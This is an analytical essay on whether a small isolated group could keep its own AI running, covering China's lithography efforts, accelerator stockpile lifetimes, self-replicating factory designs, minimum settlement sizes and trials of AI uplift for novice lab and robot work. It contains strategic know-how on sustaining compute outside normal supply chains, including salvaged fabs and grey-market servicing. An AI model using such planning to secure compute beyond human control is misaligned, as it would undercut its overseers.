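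Potkin's December 2025 Reuters investigation, *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, describes a secret prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in Shenzhen. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and has produced EUV light since early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it using parts from old ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Potkin's sources said copying ASML's machine would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. China had offered experts abroad signing bonuses of $420,000 to $700,000, and some recruits worked under false names.

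About 100 recent graduates take lithography machines apart and try to reassemble them, while a camera at each desk films their work. Recordings like these could eventually let an AI system learn skills that nobody has written down, though no such use has been reported.

According to Tom's Hardware, more than 3,000 researchers work on the programme, but as of August 2026 the machine had not exposed a wafer. One Chinese light source produced around 100 watts, against about 600 for ASML's. Potkin's sources said the optics were an even bigger obstacle. The government wants working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML took 13 years to get from its first delivered prototypes to commercial chips. To meet the 2030 date, China would have to do most of the same work in five years, but it knows the method works and employs people who have done it before.

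Outside experts are more sceptical. In October 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex unveiled another EUV light source and said that 90% of its components were Chinese. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the light source performs far below what a fab needs and that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. They also suspect that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade other governments that export controls are pointless.

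SMIC's best mass-production process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre using deep ultraviolet (DUV) multipatterning. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest accelerators fits 224 million. These figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

A teardown in TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) confirmed that SMIC uses N+3 for a production-quality Huawei phone processor. TechInsights doubts that the process will work for AI accelerators, because they are much larger. The reason is that defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so the share of working chips falls with area:

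yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose D is 0.3 per square centimetre, a figure chosen only for illustration. Then 74% of phone chips measuring 100 square millimetres would work. The processors in Huawei's 2025 accelerator measured about 665 square millimetres, and only 14% of chips that size would work. Huawei cut the size of each processor to about 400 square millimetres in its 2026 model, the Ascend 950, which would raise the yield to 30% at the same defect rate. Epoch AI thinks low yield is the likely reason for the change.

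Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the computing performance of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators of all types in 2026, with the combined computing power of about 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce. Memory is the tightest limit. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's accelerators will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half will use slower memory that Chinese firms can supply, and the rest will depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled.

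Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows what this supply can support. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion. Cottier's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) puts this at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has bigger sites. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that one of them, which also uses Huawei chips, has the computing power of 123,000 H100s. Both sites appear to use the Ascend 910C, and analysts who took one of these chips apart found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

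After 20 years, China, with 1.4 billion people and a huge electronics industry, still depends on foreign parts for its best accelerators and for the machines that make them. For nearly all of that time, its engineers had no AI that could do much of their work, so its slow progress is weak evidence about a group with such AI, though better evidence about which steps are hard. China had money, graduates and examples of the finished machines, but it still needed former ASML staff to get a prototype working.

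China also wants millions of competitive accelerators a year, far more than a small group would need. A group that only had to keep its existing AI running could get by with a stockpile, salvaged equipment or older chips.

### How long a stockpile would last

There is little public evidence on how long accelerators last. The research group AI Impacts puts their lifetime at about five to seven years but gives no measurements. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that faulty processors and memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100 accelerators. If every interruption meant a dead accelerator, the failure rate would be 9% a year. The real rate was probably lower, since a restart fixes some faults.

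Suppose a group has N accelerators, needs at least M of them and loses a fraction f of those in use each year. If it runs them all from the start, the stock lasts

years = ln(N ÷ M) ÷ −ln(1 − f)

If the group ran all 100,000 of its accelerators and 9% failed each year, it would be down to the 10,000 it needs after about 24 years (2.30 ÷ 0.094). If it instead ran only 10,000 and kept the other 90,000 switched off as spares, it would use 900 spares a year, so they would last 100 years.

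| Failures per year | All 100,000 running | 10,000 running, the rest in storage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 years | 180 years |
| 9% | 24 years | 100 years |
| 17% (an average life of six years) | 12 years | 53 years |

The longest times in the table are unrealistic, because the formula assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones and that chips in storage don't age. The group would also need spare power supplies, cooling pumps and network switches. Even so, a careful group could probably keep its AI running for a decade or more without making any advanced chips.

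Such a stockpile is expensive but affordable. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000, so 100,000 of them would cost $4 billion. A group that needed only 1,000 at a time could buy 10,000 for $400 million, and they would last just as long.

If the group's need for accelerators doubled every year, it would go from using 10,000 to using all 100,000 in a little over three years, even if none failed. China has run into the same problem with memory. Its companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

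### Salvage and older chips

A group could try to delay running out of chips by taking over or buying used chipmaking machines, which banks regularly auction, according to Potkin. Keeping the machines running is harder than getting them. A bill before the US Congress would ban companies from servicing the ASML machines already installed at China's main chipmakers, and Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs are preparing for this by using independent engineers and grey-market parts. The group would also need fresh supplies, such as light-sensitive coatings, which typically keep for only about a year and so can't be stockpiled for a decade as processors can.

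Older processes could still provide a useful amount of computing. Google built its first AI chip, the TPU, in 2015 on a 28 nm process. China's new DUV machines can reportedly print chips of that generation in a single exposure. The TPU could do 92 trillion simple operations a second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100, so about 215,000 TPUs would match 10,000 H100s in raw arithmetic. They would draw about 16 megawatts, compared with 7 for the H100s, which is a modest increase given that the TPU is seven years older.

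Memory speed is a much bigger problem. The TPU could read only 34 gigabytes a second from its external memory, about a hundredth of what an H100 can. A language model has to read its stored parameters repeatedly as it generates text, so memory speed often limits how fast it can run. When it does, the group might need a million TPUs to replace 10,000 H100s. A newer chip design could use faster memory and still be made on the same 28 nm process, but the group would then have to make or buy that memory.

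The group would need few chips by the industry's standards. About 180 chips of the TPU's size fit on a wafer, so if half of them worked, 215,000 good ones would take about 2,400 wafers. TSMC's first fab in Japan, which makes 28 nm and somewhat newer chips, can process 55,000 wafers a month, so less than two days of its output would meet the group's entire need. But the fab cost $8.6 billion and took more than two and a half years to build, and it relies on outside suppliers for its wafers, gases, chemicals and spare parts.

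The group would prefer a plant a thousand times smaller, but nobody sells one that can make chips like these. Some of the machinery could be simpler at that scale. Electron-beam machines can write a pattern directly onto a wafer without masks. They are far too slow for a commercial fab, but that matters less to a group that needs only a few wafers a week. The group would still have to obtain the beam machine, furnaces, vacuum pumps, pure gases, and people or robots to run the equipment. Hobbyists have made chips in home workshops, but those chips are vastly simpler than a 28 nm processor with billions of transistors.

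## Engineering designs and small-scale attempts at self-sufficient industry

A small group might fit much of industry onto one site, though home workshops can't replace a chip fab. Engineers have explored this mainly by designing factories for the Moon, where freight is so expensive that a factory has to make most of its own parts, while hobbyists have built real machines. Both struggle with closure, the ability of a system to make all its own parts, because some parts are far harder to make than the rest.

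### Why the last few per cent are hardest

A hypothetical machine shop weighs 100 tonnes, including its foundry. It can make 95% of its own mass, consisting of the heavy frames, gears, shafts and casings. Its operators buy the other 5 tonnes, mostly chips, bearings and gearbox oil.

If the owners decide to make the bearings too, they need chromium steel, a furnace to harden it, and grinders accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre. The grinders need better bearings than most of those they will make. Lubricating oil requires a small chemical works, which needs pumps, seals and catalysts. Chips require the whole supply chain that China has spent 20 years trying to build.

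The team behind the 1980 lunar factory study, which appeared as NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), worked out when such a list comes to an end. Let m be the average number of new kinds of part that the shop must add in order to make one existing kind. If m is 1 or more, the list grows forever. If m is below 1 and stays the same from round to round, a shop that starts with N kinds of part ends up with

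total kinds of part = N ÷ (1 − m)

A shop that starts with 1,000 kinds of part would end up with 2,000 if m is 0.5, 10,000 if m is 0.9, and 100,000 if m is 0.99. Designers can reduce m by using the same motor or bearing in many machines, so that a new machine adds few new kinds of part.

The NASA team also argued that a finite list must exist, because the world contains a finite number of machines made of a finite number of parts. But that list could still include every machine and part in the world economy. The team acknowledged that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy".

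Raw materials follow the same pattern. The team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain the elements it is made of. In every case they tried, 90% closure took 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory that used only 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for one that used the same 84 elements as American industry. The last 10% takes so much more soil because some elements are very rare in it.

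### How the need for vitamins grows

If the shop keeps buying its vitamins, the few parts it can't make, the amount it needs each year is

vitamins = (1 − c) × (g + d) × K

where c is closure, g is the growth rate, d is the share of equipment that wears out each year, and K is the mass of the shop. Suppose that 5% of the equipment wears out each year.

| Growth of the shop | Vitamins in year 1, 95% closure | Vitamins in year 10, 95% closure | Vitamins in year 10, 99% closure |
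|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 tonnes | 0.25 tonnes | 0.05 tonnes |
| 10% a year | 0.75 tonnes | 1.8 tonnes | 0.35 tonnes |
| Doubling every year | 5.25 tonnes | 2,700 tonnes | 540 tonnes |

A stockpile of 50 tonnes of vitamins would last 200 years if the shop didn't grow and nothing spoiled, but less than three and a half years if the shop doubled every year. Raising closure from 95% to 99% would cut the vitamins needed per machine by four-fifths, but at that growth rate the stockpile would last only about two years longer.

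Closure by mass also omits what the machines use up as they run. If the shop used 2 tonnes of cutting oil a year, it would need eight times as much oil as replacement parts, but a list of what the shop is made of would include almost none of that oil. Designers of lunar factories measure closure by mass because they pay for freight by the kilogram. For a group on Earth, the number of outside suppliers it still needs is a better measure.

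### Factories designed for the Moon

NASA's 1980 design starts with a 100-tonne "seed" factory that lands on the Moon and copies itself in one year of working time, which the team's growth table counts as two calendar years. Robots dig up soil, chemical plants separate it into elements, and other machines cast and cut parts and assemble them. Solar cells supply 1.7 megawatts. After ten working years, a factory that used all its output to copy itself would become 512 factories, or more than 12,000 if they all worked together on each new copy.

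The team called its figures "only crude estimates" and put the chemical plants, for example, at anywhere from 15 to 76 tonnes. The design allows only 3 tonnes for making electronics. It also relies on robots that can build and repair everything without people, which nobody could make in 1980. Another design from that year, in the Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review*, was even more optimistic. It proposed a 37-tonne installation whose machine shop could copy the main equipment in 90 days, but nobody has built either design.

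*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting with a simpler set of machines that can't copy itself. This first set weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes five small excavators, eight 3D printers, a metal refinery and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth control at first. The first set makes a cruder second set out of poor alloys, which weighs 2.5 times as much for the same work. Each later generation makes better materials and more of its own electronics, with the local share rising from 90% to 95%, 99% and finally 100%.

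In their model, this takes about 20 years and between 12 and 41 tonnes of cargo. The larger amount leads to much faster growth, ending with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and up to 100,000 robots, compared with 156 tonnes and 60 robots for the smaller amount.

Like the vitamins in the machine shop, electronics are a small share of the first set's mass, about 5%. But at the same proportion, 40,000 tonnes of equipment would contain 2,000 tonnes of electronics, almost 50 times the total cargo. Metzger and colleagues found that imports keep growing exponentially unless chips are made on the Moon. They therefore assume that robots can build lithography machines there as easily as people build them on Earth. This is probably the weakest step in the plan, given how much trouble China has had with lithography on Earth. Their cost estimate also excludes developing the technology and paying the people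 who operate the robots.

The speed of growth depends on how fast the machines make parts. The model's fastest case assumes that each printer makes 0.5 kilograms an hour, whereas commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15. At the commercial rate, a generation could take ten years instead of two. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts in them, which would be faster.

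In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev (2026) recalculated the output of this first set under three less favourable assumptions, which cut it from 24.5 tonnes a year to 2.24. The second set would weigh about 19 tonnes, so making it would take nearly nine years instead of nine months, and many of the original machines might wear out before it was finished.

Wear can also stop growth. In another of Turyshev's calculations, a settlement that receives 3,000 tonnes of equipment a year reaches its target size in nine years if nothing wears out, and about 13 if machines wear out at a realistic rate. With 1,000 tonnes a year it never reaches that size, because old equipment eventually fails as fast as new equipment arrives. Turyshev thinks pilot plants that use local resources are credible within 10 to 20 years, but that renewing a broad range of industry locally would take decades more.

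### Smaller machines and simpler parts

A smaller machine is easier to launch but harder to design so that it can make all its own parts. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a spacecraft of under 100 kilograms that could copy 70% of its own mass from asteroid material. It would carry chips, solar cells, lasers and wiring from Earth, because printers that can make electronics weigh more than 100 kilograms, too much for the probe to carry.

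Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, tries to achieve closure by designing out the parts that are hardest to make. Ellery's *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* rules out modern chips because a chip factory costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 physical and chemical processes. Ellery instead proposes vacuum tubes, the glass devices that computers used before transistors. According to Space.com's *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, these need only nickel, tungsten, glass and an alloy called Kovar. The motors use coils of wire instead of permanent magnets, so they need no rare earths.

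Ellery's team has built some pieces of a self-replicating machine. Its first printed motor worked poorly because of friction between the plastic parts. A metal version turned, but only about once a second. The team then switched to a conventional motor design and printed the steel layers of its core on a commercial laser machine. It has also used a simple neural network to steer a small rover. This work is still far from a machine that mines its own metal and copies itself. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) adds that full closure would require material from asteroids as well as the Moon.

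A group that relies on AI for its engineering can simplify almost everything except its computers. Vacuum tubes could control a lathe but not run advanced AI. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used about 18,000 tubes and 150 kilowatts, or roughly 8 watts per tube. An H100 accelerator has 80 billion transistors. At that rate, replacing each one with a tube would take more than 600 gigawatts, which exceeds the average electricity use of the United States, and the tube version would be far slower.

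### What individuals and small teams have made

The people who have gone furthest in building things for themselves mostly did it on small budgets and without capable AI.

**Thomas Thwaites's toaster**, made almost from scratch, heated up for about five seconds when he plugged it into the mains, and then the element melted. He had smelted some of the iron in a microwave oven, melted down coins for nickel and used scrap plastic for the case.

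**RepRap** is a 3D printer that prints some of its own parts. Adrian Bowyer started the project at the University of Bath in 2005, and in 2008 one of the printers produced the plastic parts for a working copy. The materials cost around $500. As Ellery explains, RepRap can make only its plastic parts. Its builders have to buy the metal rods, motors, electronics, sensors and printing plastic, and assemble the printer by hand.

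**Open Source Ecology**, which Marcin Jakubowski founded in 2003 and runs from a farm in Missouri, is designing a set of 50 machines that a village could build and repair itself. They range from a tractor and a bread oven to a machine for making circuits. In a 2011 talk, Jakubowski said the group had built prototypes of eight of them, assembled a tractor in six days, and made 5,000 earth bricks in a day with its press. He says the machines cost a fraction of commercial prices. Builders still buy the steel, engines, hydraulic pumps and hoses. More than a decade after the talk, the set was incomplete.

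**Sam Zeloof** made a chip with six transistors in a garage in New Jersey in 2018, while still at school, and one with 100 transistors in 2021. The second chip had features about 10 micrometres wide, similar to those on Intel's first processor in 1971. He repaired a broken electron microscope bought for about $1,000 and turned an ordinary projector into a lithography machine. The wafers came from a commercial plant, which had already applied some of the layers that are hardest to make at home. Zeloof has since co-founded Atomic Semi to build small, fast chip fabs.

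| Project | Time | Cost | Best result | What the makers still bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | 9 months | £1,187.54 | Heated for about 5 seconds | Microwave oven, hairdryers, coins, scrap plastic |
| RepRap | About 3 years to the first copy | About $500 per printer | A copy that works as well as the original | Motors, electronics, sensors, rods, plastic |
| Open Source Ecology | Since 2003 | A fraction of commercial prices, by its own account | Working tractor and brick press | Steel, engines, pumps, hoses |
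| Zeloof's chips | About 3 years from 6 to 100 transistors | Mostly second-hand equipment | Roughly the technology of 1971 | Coated wafers, chemicals, laboratory equipment |

The toaster was the only one of these projects that tried to start from raw materials, and it performed worst. The other three worked fairly well because their makers bought refined materials and precise components, then did the shaping and assembly themselves, which is level 2 of self-sufficiency. AI would have helped all four with design and troubleshooting. It might well have predicted that Thwaites's heating element would melt, but it couldn't have provided purer metal.

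Zeloof's progress is probably the most encouraging example for a small group. Working alone, he reproduced a process that had taken a whole industry to develop, partly because he could draw on decades of published knowledge and buy old equipment cheaply. But even his best chip is far too simple to run AI.

### From 110 people to a hundred million

Estimates of how many people an isolated technical society needs vary enormously. In a 2010 blog post, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross guessed that keeping today's technology going would take at least 100 million people, and perhaps a billion. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, calculated that 110 people could survive on Mars without help from Earth.

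Other estimates fall in between. Metzger and colleagues mention physicist Gerard O'Neill's 1980s estimate that a space colony would need more than 10,000 people to pay for itself. *Mars Colonization* cites astronomer Chris Impey's estimate that a colony would need at least 5,000 people to survive in the long term. These estimates use different criteria, and a colony large enough to avoid inbreeding may still be unable to make equipment such as pumps.

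Stross and Salotti differ mostly because they have different standards of living in mind. Stross wanted to keep airliners, hospitals and computer chips, along with everyone who trains and supports the specialists behind them. Salotti's settlers have no computers or robots. They live under a shared dome, grow food in greenhouses, and make iron, glass, clothes and solar cells. They also start with a finished base and expect to take centuries to build a modern society.

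The two also count differently. Stross started from the number of specialists that modern industries employ, whereas Salotti added up hours of work. For each activity, Salotti estimated how many hours a year one person living alone would spend on it, then reduced that figure for larger groups, which can share equipment and specialise. A group of n people can survive if

sum of (r ÷ n^a) < hours available per person

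Here r is the number of hours an activity takes a lone settler, and a measures how easily people can share the work. Metal production, for example, takes a lone settler 5,640 hours per Martian year and has a = 0.6. In a group of 110, it takes 336 hours per person, or 37,000 hours in all.

Salotti assumes that 37,000 hours of labor, the work of about ten people on a 40-hour week, can produce all the settlement's metal. Another ten or so would run its entire chemical industry, and about three would make its solar cells. These are Salotti's rough estimates, and the stated uncertainty for metal is about two-thirds in either direction.

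The arithmetic also seems to contain an error. Salotti assumes that people spend 10 hours a day on sleep, meals and washing, and that children and old people reduce the workforce by a quarter. The time available should therefore be three-quarters of the other 14 hours, or about 7,200 hours per person in a Martian year. Salotti instead takes three-quarters of the 10 hours, which gives about 5,150. Combined with the published hours, the lower figure gives about 250 people and the corrected one gives 93, so neither gives exactly 110.

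### Adding AI to the time budget

With the corrected time available, the minimum falls from 93 people to 57 if AI supplies expertise but no physical labor. This generously assumes that AI takes over all teaching, all crop research, and everything that Salotti lists as "other activities, including innovation" in farming, energy, industry and building. People still dig, weld, cook and look after children.

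The result depends heavily on how many hours industrial work takes. The table shows how the result changes if mining, metals, chemicals and other manufacturing take 10 or 100 times as long as Salotti assumed.

| Hours needed for industry | Minimum without AI | Minimum with AI expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Salotti's estimate | 93 | 57 |
| 10 times as many | 1,200 | 830 |
| 100 times as many | 40,000 | 28,000 |

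AI expertise reduces the number of people needed by 30–40% in each row, much less than the difference between the rows. We would therefore learn more from better evidence about how long the physical work takes than from better guesses about how capable the AI is.

But comparing 93 with 57 understates what AI would do, because Salotti's method counts only hours and assumes that the settlers already know how to do everything. Ten people are unlikely to know all the chemistry that a settlement needs, however many hours they have. If a personbyte is a real limit on what one person can know, 93 people without AI would fail for lack of knowledge long before they ran out of time. An AI that could teach and direct them might make Salotti's assumption roughly true.

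It also leaves out the resources the AI itself would need. Salotti's list of industries doesn't include chipmaking, so the settlers would have to bring all the chips they would need.

A small group on Earth has advantages over Salotti's settlers because it can breathe the air, find richer ores and salvage scrap metal. Turyshev estimates that replacing and expanding equipment in a settlement of 1,000 people beyond Earth takes about 1.8 tonnes per person each year, even though the population grows by only 1%. Some of that equipment keeps people alive where there is no air, so a group on Earth would not need it.

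### How much simpler could industry be?

The machine shop at the start of this section could do without most of its vitamins. Plain bearings, which are smooth sleeves of bronze or a soft alloy, could replace ball bearings, as many machines used them before ball bearings were common. Vegetable oil and animal fat can replace mineral oil in slow machinery. A person turning a handwheel can replace the computer that controls a cutting tool. These changes might raise closure from 95% to 99% or more.

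This would have other drawbacks for the shop. Plain bearings waste more energy, natural oils spoil, and manual machines need an operator all day. Looser tolerances usually mean heavier machines that wear out sooner, as in Metzger and colleagues' second generation. The need for vitamins depends on wear as well as closure. If a shop wasn't growing, it could double its closure gap and halve its wear without needing more vitamins. So a group should sometimes keep buying a durable part, even when it could make a poor substitute itself.

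Simplifying designs greatly reduces the number of materials needed. NASA's team cut the number of elements from 84 to 18 by designing a factory around what lunar soil contains, which reduced the soil it would have to process by a factor of 66. Ellery's *Life without organic molecules* (2018) gives a similarly short list of materials for a complete set of machines, including silicone oils as lubricants and silicon steel for motors. Both are designs on paper, whereas Thwaites built a toaster from only five materials, and it failed after five seconds.

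The reduction in the number of industries is harder to estimate. The most detailed official tables of what American industries buy from one another list about 400 industries. Salotti's settlement has only about 20 kinds of productive work, but one of them is "chemical industry", which could easily include dozens of separate processes. A reasonable guess is that a group willing to accept roughly the machinery of the early twentieth century could manage with several dozen industries, plus a store of modern parts. It would eliminate the most industries by giving up whole products, such as airliners and most consumer goods, and fewer by simplifying the products it kept.

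Chips are the main exception, and robots are another. A robot arm needs precise gears, good bearings, sensors and control electronics, all of which a simplified workshop would struggle to make. The simplest kind of industry therefore needs the most human labour. A group could make its stock of chips last longer by using them only to run the AI and a few cameras and earpieces, while people did the physical work. Salotti's figures for working hours can't show whether people with no experience could cast bearings or run a furnace with this kind of AI guidance.

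## Trials of AI help with hands-on work

The best evidence on whether AI can guide beginners through physical work comes from biology laboratories. Some researchers fear that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons, so they have run experiments in which some beginners use AI and others use only the internet. Laboratory work requires different skills from machine shop work, but both involve unfamiliar equipment, steps that depend on earlier steps, and mistakes that may stay hidden for days.

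### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these trials, which took place near Boston in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

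Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told participants what result each task should produce but not how to get it, and the stock list included unneeded materials. The researchers mainly measured how many people completed three core tasks: keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

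AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

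The people without AI also did better than expected at the cell task. Biologists tend to think of keeping cells alive as a craft learned from a mentor, yet more than half of this group managed it with only the internet. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some tacit knowledge may therefore be fairly easy to pick up by watching someone do the work, even on video.

A much smaller trial produced a more encouraging result. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory a three-day task. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model finished at the first attempt, against one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. One more person in each group succeeded at the second attempt,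 which makes four against two. (The paper gives three for the group without AI, which doesn't match its own counts.)

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes internal studies in which novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more did better. It gives no completion rates. Hong and colleagues found no clear link in their cell task between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded.

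### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Most people did not finish the DNA task. They had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, which they could do entirely on a screen, and then join the pieces at the bench. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people with AI who ordered materials ordered the right ones, but only 12 finished the task. That made it look as if nearly all the difficulty lay in the physical work.

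In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported on the participants' chats and notebooks, which they had reviewed with a colleague. Many people had ordered several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 participants used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plans could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

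The AI models often gave wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues say 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. If all 60 people had started with a sound plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench.

Better models can correct bad advice, perhaps within a year or two, but they can't improve anyone's manual dexterity. Even by this more favourable count, 17 of the 29 people with a sound plan failed to carry it out.

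### Between a right answer and a working result

AI helps novices much more with on-screen tasks than with hands-on work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on difficult biology questions from about 5% to more than 17%. UK AISI found that novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan compared with novices without it.

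People lose some of the benefit of AI help before they start any manual work. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,298 people read medical scenarios and tried to identify the condition. The AI models named a correct condition 94.9% of the time when tested alone. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used other sources. The task needed no manual skill, so the loss must have come from the way people and models communicated.

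A beginner in a workshop has the same problem, because an AI system can only diagnose a fault from what someone shows or tells it. A novice who doesn't know that molten metal should look brighter won't mention its colour. A camera that films continuously might solve this if the AI system can tell what matters in the picture. UK AISI tested models on the kind of photos a laboratory novice might send, such as a contaminated dish or an instrument reading, and the models began to outscore experts in mid-2025. But 40% of the AI group in Hong and colleagues' trial never uploaded a picture.

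Unfamiliar machines may be harder for AI to interpret than standard laboratory dishes. When Romero-Severson and colleagues tried an earlier version of ChatGPT with voice and video, it kept telling volunteers to press red buttons that didn't exist. The volunteers found the video distracting and mostly went back to text. The o1 model seemed to stop inventing buttons, but its long answers slowed people down.

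Even with good advice, a person needs repetition to develop dexterity. How fast they improve depends on how soon they discover their mistakes. Someone winding a motor coil can detect a broken wire in seconds with a cheap meter, but poor insulation may not fail for months. AI could shorten that wait by suggesting a harsher test, such as running the motor hot, but somebody would still have to build the motor and run the test.

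### Learning from the records of good workers

AI can also learn skills from people who never wrote them down. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer-service workers at a company that was gradually introducing an AI assistant. The assistant had learned from past chats which replies tended to solve customers' problems, and it suggested similar replies in new chats. Productivity rose by about 15% on average, and by more among the least experienced workers, as the habits of the best workers spread to the rest.

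The study's researchers, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), say that workers kept part of the gain as lasting skill. But the top workers increasingly followed the AI's suggestions, even though this made their conversations slightly worse, and they wrote fewer original replies for later versions of the AI to learn from. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with a similar assistant at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Service became faster and customers gave higher ratings, but the assistant disrupted the work of some top performers.

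These results show that some tacit knowledge can be recovered from records. Customer service is an easy case, though, because the chat log, unlike a plant operator's logbook, contains almost everything the worker saw and did.

Whether people keep what AI teaches them seems to depend on how they use it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT for data-science tasks outside their skills. Those with ChatGPT scored higher than consultants without it but lower than experts, and they showed no sign of knowing more once it was taken away. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) tested 673 German IT apprentices. AI raised their performance by 26–31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training, without reducing their immediate understanding of the work.

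In one trial, medical students who practised with AI as part of a structured course did better than their peers when tested without it. Zhang (2026), in *Effect of an AI-Assisted Positron Emission Tomography/Computed Tomography Analysis Platform on Image*, randomly assigned 68 students to practise reading body scans with or without AI. In the test, the AI group had a median score of 21 out of 30, compared with 16.5 for the other group. The AI group was better at locating and diagnosing abnormalities, but no better at describing their shape.

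A small group whose AI is always available could manage by following its instructions, even if people didn't retain the skills. Retaining them would matter more if the chips running the AI were wearing out, or if a furnace operator had to react faster than the AI could give instructions.

### Robots, repairs and engineering design

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested AI help with unfamiliar hardware. The company split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude Opus 4.1. On the tasks in a later comparison that both teams had completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. Two teams are a tiny sample, and the researchers, who use Claude every day, may have worked unusually badly without it.

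*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a June 2026 trial that gave the same tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. It worked alone, apart from a researcher who plugged in the laptop and approved its commands, and finished in under ten minutes. These tasks were mostly programming, such as connecting to the robot's camera. Claude still couldn't steer the ball back, which people using a hand controller had learned to do after some practice.

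The evidence on repair and assembly is thinner. PYMNTS's *Blue-Collar Workers Turn to AI, One Photo at a Time* describes Google data from July 2026 in which manual workers such as mechanics use AI with images and video at twice the average rate. That suggests they find it useful, but the data don't measure whether they fix more machines. An older experiment without AI gives some idea of how much good instructions can help. In 2003 Arthur Tang and colleagues had people assemble toy bricks, and using a headset to display each step over the bricks cut errors by 82%. But the researchers knew every step in advance.

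Tests of engineering design mostly stop before anyone makes anything. *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (2026) examines how well seven models turn a written description into a three-dimensional drawing. One example is a plate 4 mm thick with six evenly spaced holes around a 60 mm circle. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets harder design problems and uses simulations to check the answers. A simulation can show that a bracket is too weak, but it usually won't show that a plate will warp when a machinist clamps it.

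Process tuning, the search for machine settings that give a good product, is perhaps closer to what a small group would need. In 2023 Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, the chip-equipment maker, had engineers and optimisation programs compete to tune a simulated etching process as cheaply as possible. The engineers made better progress at first, and the programs did better close to the target. Letting an expert start and a program finish cost half as much as using engineers alone. The programs started with no information about etching. A modern AI system trained on the literature might be able to replace the expert in the first stage, but the experiment didn't test one.

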